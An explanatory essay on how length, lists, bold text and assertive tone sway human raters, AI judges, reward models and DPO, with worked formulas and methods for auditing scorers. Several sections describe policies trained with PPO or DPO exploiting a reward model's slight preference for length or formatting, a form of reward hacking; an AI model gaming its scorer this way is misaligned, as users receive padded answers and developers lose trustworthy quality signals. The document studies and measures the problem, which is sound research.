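Longer essays got lower ratings, contrary to what the researchers expected, and most of the difference was among the weak essays. The researchers treated the expert scores as the true quality of the essays, but the first study had given reason to doubt that, so the result may not mean that student teachers are biased against length.

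The earlier notation shows the problem. Let the experts' score be $E = q + b\ell$ and the student teachers' rating be $R = q + c\ell$, where $c$ is the credit that student teachers give for length beyond its part in quality. Substituting for $q$ gives

$$R = E + (c-b)\,\ell.$$

With the expert score held constant, the experiment measures only the difference $c-b$, which was negative. This could be because the experts are fair ($b=0$) and the student teachers are too hard on long essays ($c<0$), or because the experts give too much credit for length ($b>0$) and the student teachers are fair ($c=0$). In the second case, the longer of two essays with the same expert score is worse, and the student teachers were right to mark it down.

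Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge both readings but prefer the first. They find it implausible that novices would be less biased than highly trained experts, and they conclude that the experts are at least partly right to give credit for length. That argument is weak, because they also cite evidence that experienced raters' scores follow length slightly more closely than novices' do. The first reading is better supported by their suggestion that many language teachers see writing in a foreign language as a matter of avoiding mistakes. Long, weak essays contain many mistakes, and the student teachers marked those essays down most.

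The selected essays were also unusual, since only 15 of the 195 low-scoring essays in the pool were long and only 22 of the 350 high-scoring ones were short. However, chance errors in the expert scores are unlikely to explain the result. A short essay's high score is more likely than most to be due to luck, so new raters should have scored such an essay lower than a long one with the same expert score, but they scored it slightly higher.

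Neither study establishes how much of the length effect is bias. The researchers suspect the answer depends on genre, because an argumentative essay needs room to develop, while readers expect an e-mail to be concise.

### Length in AI answers

Requests to a chatbot vary far more in genre than exam questions do. Fluency is not a reason to favor longer chatbot answers, as it is in exams, but a longer answer may still give the reader more information.

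Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the words in an answer from the information in it. They assume that the quality a judge sees in a response $z$ to an instruction $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x).$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the response. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and toxicity but not on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the response, measured as conditional entropy. This is roughly how much information the response contains that the instruction doesn't already determine.

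In one study, researchers had GPT-4 answer 805 instructions in several styles and then compare those answers with its ordinary ones. Answers pasted in three times, which added words but no information, won less than half of their comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost heavily. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. When the researchers set word limits, the win rate rose from 21% for answers averaging 146 words to 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913.

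Twenty-five professionals and researchers with expertise in language models had similar tastes. They chose the concise answers 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6%. The researchers then replaced each opposing answer with one from the same 200-word length band. The concise answers won 29.6% of these comparisons and the detailed ones 56.0%, so much of the penalty for concise answers came from being compared with longer ones. Concise answers still lost most comparisons, perhaps because they left out things that other short answers included, or because lengths can differ a good deal within a band.

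The split between desirability and information is useful because it shows that judges don't reward length itself, but it doesn't establish that the extra information is part of quality. Entropy rises with anything hard to predict, whether or not the reader needs it, so desirability has to account for usefulness. The evidence also consists of preferences, which someone checking for length bias has reason to doubt.

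Kobrin and colleagues proposed scoring texts that differ only in length, but such texts are hard to make. In the JudgmentBench study, Yang and colleagues had outputs of deliberately different quality, and the better ones were almost always longer. They generated new outputs so that the weaker ones were longer, but they still could not separate length bias from real differences in quality. A longer output may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an output to meet a word target may change more than its length.

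Chen and colleagues had the same trouble with single sentences. Their first attempts at harmless padding used phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", which add claims that were not in the evidence. After they filtered out such phrases, their three annotators still disagreed about elaboration. One counted more precise naming as a change to a sentence's claim, and the other two almost never did.

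A more direct approach is to measure what readers gain from an answer. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, a 2026 study of how people check AI answers, found that length helped readers catch errors only up to a point. Participants had an estimated 54% chance of rejecting a wrong answer if it was of medium length, compared with 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long.

*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined what happened after students told an AI tutor that they were confused. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding after the researchers controlled for length, but longer replies were associated with worse understanding and more renewed confusion. The researchers did not vary length experimentally, and harder problems may have led to longer replies. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found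 no consistent link between length and difficulty. In conversations about finance, longer answers were associated with fewer predicted misunderstandings when the text was hard to read, perhaps because the extra words explained the difficult ones.

The right length may therefore depend on the request, as Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue for reward models in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They say that "Explain to me like I'm five" calls for a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy calls for a direct one. The idea is sensible, although the first request is for simplicity more than length.

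One study's evidence that some questions need long answers is partly circular. The researchers called a pair of answers length-sensitive if the rater had chosen the longer one and length-neutral if the rater had chosen the shorter, without looking at the question. A reward model with ordinary training got 19% of the length-sensitive pairs wrong, and a method for removing length bias raised that to 45%. But any model that stops favoring long answers will tend to do worse on pairs selected because the long answer won, so the increase doesn't show that those questions needed long answers.

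### Lists and hedging

Formatting can matter to the person using an answer even when it doesn't change what the answer claims. For every item, Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed that adding or removing lists, bold type or headings left a scientific claim unchanged. But someone installing software may need numbered steps to keep their place. Someone who asks whether to confront a friend gains little from bullet points, which can hide how one consideration relates to another.

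Hedging is harder to classify. *BiasReducer* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce biases in reward models, lists hedging as a superficial feature when cautious language is preferred regardless of how good the answer is. Chen and colleagues at first counted adding hedges as a harmless edit, but dropped it from their list because a hedge changes how strongly a sentence commits to its claim. "The results suggest that the method may reduce noise" needs less evidence than "the method reduces noise." The two positions are compatible, because a scorer can account for whether an answer's confidence matches the evidence, as it should, without rewarding cautious words for their own sake.

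The same is true of other features that are often treated as biases. JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark used in *BiasReducer*, classifies concreteness as a superficial bias, along with length and assertiveness. In the tutoring study, however, concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding. "Concrete" may have slightly different meanings in the two, which is a good reason for anyone building a score to define each feature instead of copying a list of biases.

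### A written construct statement

ETS's guidelines for tests with written or spoken responses put planning before design. A developer can likewise write down what the score should measure before anyone collects preferences or prompts a judge. The statement should specify the task, the reader, how the score will be used and how to treat each feature.

Some features, such as length, should be ignored only in some comparisons. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models on school mathematics, aims only to keep length from making a difference between equally correct answers, and to keep wordiness alone from putting a wrong answer ahead of a right one. A scorer can meet that standard in mathematics and still give credit for a full explanation elsewhere.

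For example, the construct statement for an assistant that answers the public's questions about over-the-counter medicines might begin: "The score measures how well an answer enables an adult without medical training to act correctly and safely on the question asked. We will use it to compare versions of the assistant and to train new ones." The features then fall into three groups.

| Feature | Status | Rule for the scorer |
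|---|---|---|
| Correct facts about doses, interactions and side effects | Relevant | A dangerous error outweighs everything else |
| Warnings | Relevant | Credit those that could change what this reader does |
| Expressed confidence | Relevant | Mark down both false certainty and needless hedging |
| Sophisticated vocabulary | Irrelevant | Give no credit |
| Praise for the question | Irrelevant | Give no credit |
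| Spelling slips that leave the meaning clear | Irrelevant | Ignore, except in the name of a drug or a dose |
| Length | Conditional | Credit extra words only for information this reader needs, and respect any length the request sets |
| Lists | Conditional | Credit them for steps, schedules or comparisons |
| Reassuring tone | Conditional | Credit it if the question shows worry, but never in place of a warning |

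Another task would need a different table. For instance, spelling was irrelevant by design in the test that Walsh and Ivan studied, but it would be relevant for an assistant that proofreads job applications.

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with paracetamol. Two answers both say that most adults can and identify who should ask a pharmacist first, but the second also includes a bulleted list of brand names and a closing summary. Under these rules, the second answer gets no credit for its list or extra length. If the person had asked how to space the doses over a day, a list of times would deserve credit.

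Scorers are most likely to disagree about the conditional rules, so it makes sense to have several people apply them separately to sample answers first. Chen and colleagues did not tell annotators whether a more precise name changes a claim. They added a rule only after collecting the labels, and had to leave out all 92 items that tested added length. In the medicines example, "information this reader needs" is the phrase that most needs such a trial. A few examples would make it clearer. For someone combining two painkillers, the maximum daily dose counts, but the year a drug came on the market does not.

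## How length and style get into reward models and preference losses

A construct statement defines what should count, but surface features can still affect the score when developers choose pairs of responses, ask raters to judge them, fit a reward model to the judgments or train a policy to score well. The remedy depends on the step at which this happens. Better instructions may help if raters favor long answers, but not if the better answer in most training pairs happens to be the longer one, or if the reward model relies on length because it can't judge the content. Policy training can also turn even a slight preference for length into answers that are nearly always long.

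### The rater's judgment

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 language models. Up to four models answered each person's opening prompt, and the person rated each answer from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, after controlling for which model wrote them, answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in lists and headings was associated with scores 1.9 points higher, and the same increase in refusals or disclaimers with scores 2.1 points lower.

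Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. This impression was almost unrelated to the density of numbers and names in an answer, which suggests that readers took length as a sign of content they hadn't checked. But a longer answer with the same density contains more facts in total, so the readers may have been right.

In public arenas, users vote between two anonymous answers, and it is hard to tell which features they respond to. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied about 137,000 votes from a French government arena. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when they considered bold alone, 19% after they added other formatting, and 11% after they also added length and language. The last figure would turn an even contest into a 52.6% chance of winning. In the full model, length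 was associated with 8% higher odds, and lists had no clear effect. As with the proxes in Page's formula, each estimate depends on what else is in the model, because long answers tend to have more lists and more bold text.

Tone is easier to study by experiment. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 more carefully. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when an answer was assertive. They also found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness correlated .68 with the overall quality scores that other crowdworkers gave. The researchers' own checks are not a neutral standard, but the result suggests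 that asking raters about accuracy instead of overall quality may not avoid the problem, because tone affected the accuracy judgments too.

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* that when the request was for programming help, people preferred shorter explanations while AI judges preferred longer ones. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge may therefore introduce a preference that users don't share.

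AI judges can respond strongly to formatting alone. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed a given kind of formatting from answers and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the versions with and without it. The model favored bold text in 89.5% of comparisons and lists in 76%, counting ties as half. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges ranked medical answers 1.3 places higher for each doubling in length. That comparison didn't hold content fixed, so the longer answers may have deserved some of the rise.

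### The choice of pairs

Long answers can win most comparisons even if no rater cares about length. Suppose a developer has a model write one thorough answer and one hasty answer to each prompt, and the thorough answers are usually longer. A reward model trained on these pairs could do well by preferring longer answers, even if the raters were careful.

Some training pairs are labeled by the instruction used to generate them, without a rater. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used one such dataset, RLCD, in which a language model writes the rejected answer after an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". The preferred answer was longer in 63% of pairs, a skew that must come from how the model wrote the answers.

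Another common method is to sample several answers to a prompt, score them, and pair the best with the worst. This gives a clear contrast in quality, but if scores correlate with length, it also widens the difference in length. Suppose that scores and lengths are normally distributed and correlate at .5. If we draw two answers at random, the higher-scoring one will be 0.56 standard deviations longer on average. If we draw five, the best will average 1.16 standard deviations longer than the worst. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) selects pairs this way but subtracts a length penalty from the scores, so that preferred and rejected answers are about equally long.

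A few badly chosen training pairs can be enough to create a preference in a reward model. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a GPT-4-labeled collection, and removed every pair containing the formatting they wanted to study. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in formatting.

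| Pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

At 0.70%, the added pairs numbered no more than about 500. They had so much effect partly because the remaining data contained no examples of the formatting to counteract them. The two answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, so the model could fit those pairs only by favoring it. A few hundred such pairs would probably matter less in ordinary data, where formatted answers sometimes lose. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a preference from a few hundred examples when its other data contain no evidence about it, but it doesn't show that 1% is a dangerous level for preference data in general.

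The researchers also conclude from the first row that removing formatted pairs does not fully eliminate a bias towards bold text. The evidence for this is weaker, because with 200 test pairs the sampling error is up to 3.5 percentage points.

### Fitting the reward model

The preference loss gives a model a reason to use length whenever length helps to predict the choices. Consider a Bradley–Terry model whose only information about a pair is which response is longer. It gives the longer response $w$ points and the shorter one none. If the longer response wins 64% of the pairs, the average loss is

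$$L(w) = -0.64\,\ln\sigma(w) - 0.36\,\ln\sigma(-w).$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(w) = 0.64$, which gives $w = \ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.58$. The loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, with no weight on length, and falls to 0.653 with this weight. The model now predicts 64% of the choices correctly from length alone.

The weight on length is the same whether raters prefer longer answers or better answers merely tend to be longer. In the second case, a reward model that could measure quality perfectly would not need length. But if the model can identify the better answer in only half the pairs, and the longer answer also wins 64% of the time in the other half, 0.58 is still the best weight for that other half. The model then uses length as a proxy for the quality differences it can't detect, even if no rater favored longer answers.

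Singhal and colleagues found signs of this in reward models they trained on three datasets. The last column of the table gives the average correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Longer answer preferred | Accuracy of reward model | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | Human raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | .72 |
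| Stack (technical questions) | Upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | .55 |
| RLCD (conversations) | Instructions to the writer | 63.1% | 80% | .67 |

Of the three datasets, WebGPT had the weakest skew towards long answers, but its reward model had the strongest correlation with length. That model was also the least accurate of the three, only six points better than always picking the longer answer. Perhaps quality was hardest to judge in WebGPT, so the model relied more on length. Three datasets are too few to confirm this, but the researchers' training records also suggest it. For most pairs, the gap between the two rewards stayed close to zero. When the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher reward, and the model's most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer was the correct choice.

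Balancing the RLCD pairs by length reduced the correlation only from .67 to .62, so length skew in the pairs can't fully explain it. But these were small models from 2023, and *One Bias After Another* reports that some leading reward models now penalize wordiness instead.

A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can also learn to prefer a format even if no rater expressed that preference and no pair tested it. The loss compares a response only with others to the same prompt, so adding an amount $C(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ leaves the loss unchanged. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model takes the prompt and response as a single text. The model can therefore associate $C(x)$ with the usual format of responses to $x$ instead of with the prompt itself. They call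 this prompt-template bias.

Suppose every request for a technical article comes with two technical articles to compare, and every request for an advertisement comes with two advertisements. No pair compares an article with an advertisement, so the reward model could score articles three points higher on average without increasing the loss. This causes harm only when the policy answers a request for an advertisement with an article.

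Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompts and responses in 20 formats and trained a reward model on it. The model scored technical articles much higher than other formats. For a prompt requesting an advertising phrase about healthy eating, it gave a technical article −3.01 and an actual advertisement −3.15. The gap is small, equivalent to raters choosing the article 53% of the time, but the advertisement should have scored higher. More pairs like those in the training data would not correct this error, but pairs comparing an advertisement with an article for the same prompt would.

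The argument is sound, but the evidence for harm to trained policies is thin. The researchers say they saw policies start using a single format when they developed commercial products. Their published tests of trained policies measure knowledge, reasoning and conversation, but do not check whether answers follow the format the user requested.

### Length in DPO's implicit reward

DPO has no separate reward model, so fitting the preferences and training the policy happen in one step. As Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, its loss has the same form as a reward model's loss, with an implicit reward in place of the score. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), the implicit reward is

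$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to that starting point. Each term compares the probability of one token under the two models. If the average term is $g$, then

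$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,T\,g,$$

so the same average gain per token yields twice the reward at twice the length.

For instance, let $\beta$ be 0.1 and $g$ be 0.05, which means that each token has become about 5% more probable. A preferred response of 100 tokens then has an implicit reward of 0.5, and one of 200 tokens has a reward of 1.0. If the rejected response still has a reward of zero, the loss is 0.47 for the first pair and 0.31 for the second. The change per token is the same in both pairs, but the longer response counts as more strongly preferred because it has more tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026) therefore replaced the sum with an average over tokens.

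DPO has no preference for long responses at the start of training, because the model being trained and the reference model are identical and every response has an implicit reward of zero. After that, the same average change in log-probability per token moves a long response's reward further from zero than a short one's. The long response's reward therefore falls further if training has made its tokens less probable on average.

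*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the sum penalizes long responses because each extra token lowers the log-probability. This is true of a log-probability on its own, but DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which also falls with each token. At the start of training, the two cancel exactly.

The formula also doesn't determine how long the trained model's answers will be. That depends on how likely the model is to stop at each point, which training changes only indirectly. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that the sum makes models wordy because a long preferred response contributes more terms to each update than a short one. The loss partly offsets this by giving more weight to pairs whose rewards are still close together, including those with short responses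 whose rewards have grown slowly. In the example above, if every token contributes equally, doubling the length makes the preferred response's contribution about 1.4 times as large, not twice.

Park and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences, one for conversations and one for summaries. The model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and they were longest when $\beta$ was small. Yet the preferred answers in the data were only about 5% longer than the rejected ones for conversations (79.6 against 75.7 on average) and 8% longer for summaries. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a similarly modest length difference in human preferences.

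Park and colleagues then examined the implicit reward to find the cause. It had little or no correlation with length on the training data, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the trained model's own answers. They conclude that the problem arises when the policy moves outside the range of its data, much as it does with an ordinary reward model.

Some of that correlation would appear anyway, because a model tends to choose tokens that training has made more probable. The terms of the sum are therefore positive on average in its own answers, and a longer answer has more of them. The doubling in length is better evidence that something went wrong, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the sum from the effects of the slight skew in the data and the tendency of policy training to exaggerate any preference.

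### Training the policy

That tendency follows from the usual training objective, which is to maximize reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the starting model. The best possible policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model is as likely to give a long answer as an equally good short one, and the reward model gives the long one the extra 0.58 points from the earlier example. The odds in favor of the long answer are then $(0.64/0.36)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the policy gives the long answer 64% of the time, as often as raters chose it. With $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 76% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, 99.7% of the time.

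Training usually stops short of this ideal, but the calculation shows how a feature that raters mildly prefer can end up in nearly every answer. This can happen even when the reward model correctly predicts what raters choose, as it does in the example. Park and colleagues used values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.5 and got longer answers at smaller values, which fits the pattern. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in preference data.

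Singhal and colleagues measured how much of a policy's improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models against their three reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. They then grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group, which held length roughly constant. The rest of the gain came from the shift towards longer answers.

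They also trained policies without a learned reward model, rewarding answers only for how close they came to a target length. As another comparison, they took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The win rates below are against the starting model, as judged by language models simulating human raters.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
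| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length target only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all the gain in reward came from longer answers. That estimate is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length groups. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model kept lengths closer together. With that penalty, 15% of the gain came from within length groups, so length was still the main source.

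The length target did about as well as the learned reward models on all three datasets. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated raters may favor length, but training towards a length must also have changed the answers in other ways. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length target averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of its comparisons, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. The researchers suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add more description instead. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that those reward models added almost nothing to a length target than that only length mattered.

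A similar process may affect tone. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality ratings. The models differed in many other ways, so this is only a hint that preference training caused the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the formatting preference from the added pairs carried over to the policy. They had a Llama 3 model write five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, used their reward models to pick the best and worst, and trained the Llama model on the resulting pairs with DPO. The reward models with added bold or list pairs made the policy use more of that formatting. So did the reward model with no added pairs, although the starting model already used bold text and lists heavily.

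The effect was larger when the policy kept producing new answers for the reward model to score. The researchers began with a model that used less formatting and a reward model that favored bold text and lists. After one round of DPO on 20,000 prompts, the policy used about as much formatting as a policy trained once on all 60,000. Further rounds increased the formatting, and PPO also produced more of it than the single round of DPO. Each new round starts from a policy that already uses more bold text and lists, so the reward model has more heavily formatted answers to choose from.

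## Measuring how much a score depends on length or style

Policy training can exaggerate even a scorer's slight preference for longer responses, so developers should measure that preference before training begins. To do this, they need audit data (a fixed set of responses for the scorer to rate) and a way to separate the effect of length from the effects of other features that tend to accompany it.

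### Correlation and regression

The easiest check is to correlate scores with length. This requires only scored responses, but a high correlation is ambiguous because longer answers may also be better informed or come from a better model.

Pooling responses to different prompts can also create a correlation between score and length that doesn't exist among responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine the overall level of the scores on each prompt. Suppose a reward model scores answers to coding requests at about 4 points and answers to trivia questions at about 1, and length has no effect on the scores within each group. Coding answers are longer, so the pooled data will show a strong correlation with length. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the lengths removes this correlation. Singhal and colleagues avoided the problem by correlating reward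 with length among answers to the same prompt.

Differences in scores between prompts can still carry information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to select the top 30% of responses from a pool that covered many prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt and selected again. For all six models, the second selection was less helpful than the first, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Anyone who uses scores to filter a mixed dataset should therefore measure how much the scores depend on length across prompts as well as within them.

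Regression improves on correlation by including a separate measure of quality, as Fleckenstein and colleagues did with students' proficiency. The coefficient for length then estimates how much higher a longer response scores than an equally good shorter one. However, the estimate depends on how accurate the quality measure is, and even random error in that measure can make a fair scorer look biased.

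For example, suppose that a score equals true quality exactly, and that quality correlates $r$ with length. If the measure of quality has reliability $\rho$, the regression still gives length a coefficient of

$$\frac{r(1-\rho)}{1-\rho r^2},$$

with length and true quality both in standard deviations. When $r$ is .5 and $\rho$ is .7, the coefficient is 0.18, although length adds nothing to the score. The measure captures quality imperfectly, so the regression uses length to fill in the rest. Collecting more responses would not change this, but a more reliable measure would. At a reliability of .9, the coefficient falls to 0.06.

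### Matching on quality

Another approach compares long and short responses of the same quality, which avoids assuming that the score rises linearly with quality. This is easiest where answers can be checked, as in the school mathematics used in *One Bias After Another*, an audit of five reward models.

Answers to open-ended questions are hard to match for general quality. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two answers to each question that were meant to be equally good in general, one addressing a particular user's known interests and one avoiding them. Human raters gave the answers that addressed those interests average helpfulness ratings of 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5, and the others 4.3 to 4.6. The raters may have judged the rest of an answer more harshly because it left out the user's interests, but if the difference in general quality is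 real, a scorer could pick many of the right answers without knowing anything about the user.

Testing agencies routinely compare groups matched on ability to detect differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people of equal ability have different chances of answering a test question correctly depending on their group. This method can be adapted so that responses replace test-takers, length defines the groups, and a judge's decision to accept or reject a response replaces the test question. For example, an AI judge might review 100 long and 100 short responses at each of three quality levels.

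| Quality | Long accepted | Short accepted | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 20 | 2.67 |
| Medium | 70 | 50 | 2.33 |
| High | 90 | 80 | 2.25 |

The odds of acceptance are the number accepted divided by the number rejected. At low quality they are 40/60 for long responses and 20/80 for short ones, which gives a ratio of 2.67. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the levels into a single ratio:

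$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / T_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / T_k}.$$

At quality level $k$, $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the long responses that the judge accepted and rejected, $C_k$ and $D_k$ are the same for short responses, and $T_k$ is the total. Here

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{16 + 17.5 + 9}{6 + 7.5 + 4} = \frac{42.5}{17.5} = 2.43.$$

The odds of acceptance are therefore about 2.4 times as high for a long response as for a short one of the same quality, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 3.5.

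ETS converts such ratios to its delta scale, on which this one is $-2.35 \ln 2.43$, or about −2.1. The negative sign means the short responses are at a disadvantage. ETS classes DIF as large if its absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and this result meets both conditions.

Responses need to be matched on quality because a judge that ignores length can have nearly the same overall acceptance rates as one that favors long responses. The judge in the table accepts 67% of long responses and 50% of short ones. Suppose a second judge ignores length and accepts 30% of low-quality responses, 60% of medium-quality ones and 85% of high-quality ones. If half of the long responses are high quality and a fifth are low quality, while a fifth of the short responses are high quality and half are low quality, this judge accepts 66.5% of long responses and 50% of short ones. Its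 Mantel–Haenszel ratio is 1 because it accepts long and short responses at the same rate within each quality level.

A single ratio can hide opposite effects. If a judge favored long responses at low quality and short ones at high quality, the two effects could cancel, so it helps to examine each quality level separately. It also helps to examine different kinds of request separately, since length may count toward quality under the construct statement for some of them. A large ratio doesn't prove unfairness. In testing, it prompts a review of whether the question measures something irrelevant. For instance, if the quality levels reflect only factual accuracy, the judge may favor long responses because they contain useful explanations.

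The method fails if the measure used for matching is itself biased. If the developer matches responses on human ratings that have their own length bias, the comparison measures only the difference between the judge's bias and the raters', as in Fleckenstein and colleagues' experiment with student teachers. Suppose the human raters favor length as strongly as the judge in the table, with an odds ratio of 2.43. A judge with the same bias would then get a ratio of 1 and appear fair, while a judge with no bias would get 0.41 and appear to penalize length.

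Test agencies have a version of this problem because they usually match people on total test scores. If every question disadvantages the same group, the total does too, and the method detects only questions that disadvantage that group more than average. For AI responses, safer matching measures include whether code passes its tests or how many required facts an answer contains. These measures leave out parts of quality, but they don't depend on how raters feel about length.

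### Editing one feature and rewriting twice

Scoring a response before and after an edit avoids the need to match different texts. If the edit changes only the length, any change in the score must be due to length. But developers often ask a language model to make the edit, and it changes other things as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o almost always corrected typos, even when told to change only the feature under study.

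One experiment demonstrated the problem with a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The researchers added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, and had GPT-4o rewrite vowel-initial reviews to start with a consonant and the others to start with a vowel. One review with typos began with "It" and had a reward of −7.6. The rewritten version began with "Great", had no typos, and scored −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, but the typos caused the difference.

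RATE's solution is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original feature, and to compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite of the film review began with "It" again, had no typos and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. For length, let $\mathrm{Re}(y, \text{long})$ be a rewrite of response $y$ that makes it longer. If $y$ is short, its contribution to the estimate is

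$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,\text{long})\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,\text{long}),\text{short})\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward. For a long response, the order is reversed, and the difference is still the long version's reward minus the short version's. Averaging over all the responses gives the estimated effect of length.

In one example from Reber and colleagues, an untidy list of the advantages of solid-state drives received a reward of 0.134. GPT-4o made the list longer but also tidied its layout and capitalization, and the reward rose to 0.174. When GPT-4o shortened it again, the reward fell to 0.163. The apparent benefit of length is therefore 0.040 with one rewrite and 0.010 with two. Across their eight randomly chosen examples for length, the average benefit is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight examples are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how much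 of an apparent length effect can come from the rewriting itself.

The estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. First, the unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo when lengthening a text as when shortening one. Second, those changes must affect the reward by the same amount whatever the text's length. If tidy formatting helped long answers more than short ones, for example, the estimate would include that difference.

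Reber and colleagues tested the method on cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. As they added more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while estimates based on one rewrite or none moved away from zero. They also applied the method to a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, which should not respond to length. As they varied the sample until all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short, a raw comparison showed a growing apparent effect of length, while RATE's estimate remained close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

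When the researchers applied the method to several leading reward models of the time, they estimated a much smaller effect of length than raw comparisons showed. They suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artifact of those comparisons. They also tested a model designed to correct several biases in an earlier one, including length bias. The newer model had improved less than a raw comparison indicated, and it may have begun to penalize complexity.

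These results are good evidence against treating a raw correlation as a measure of bias, but weaker evidence that length bias is unimportant, because policy training can exploit even a small effect. An average can also hide differences between responses, and lengthening short answers may change their scores by a different amount than shortening long ones.

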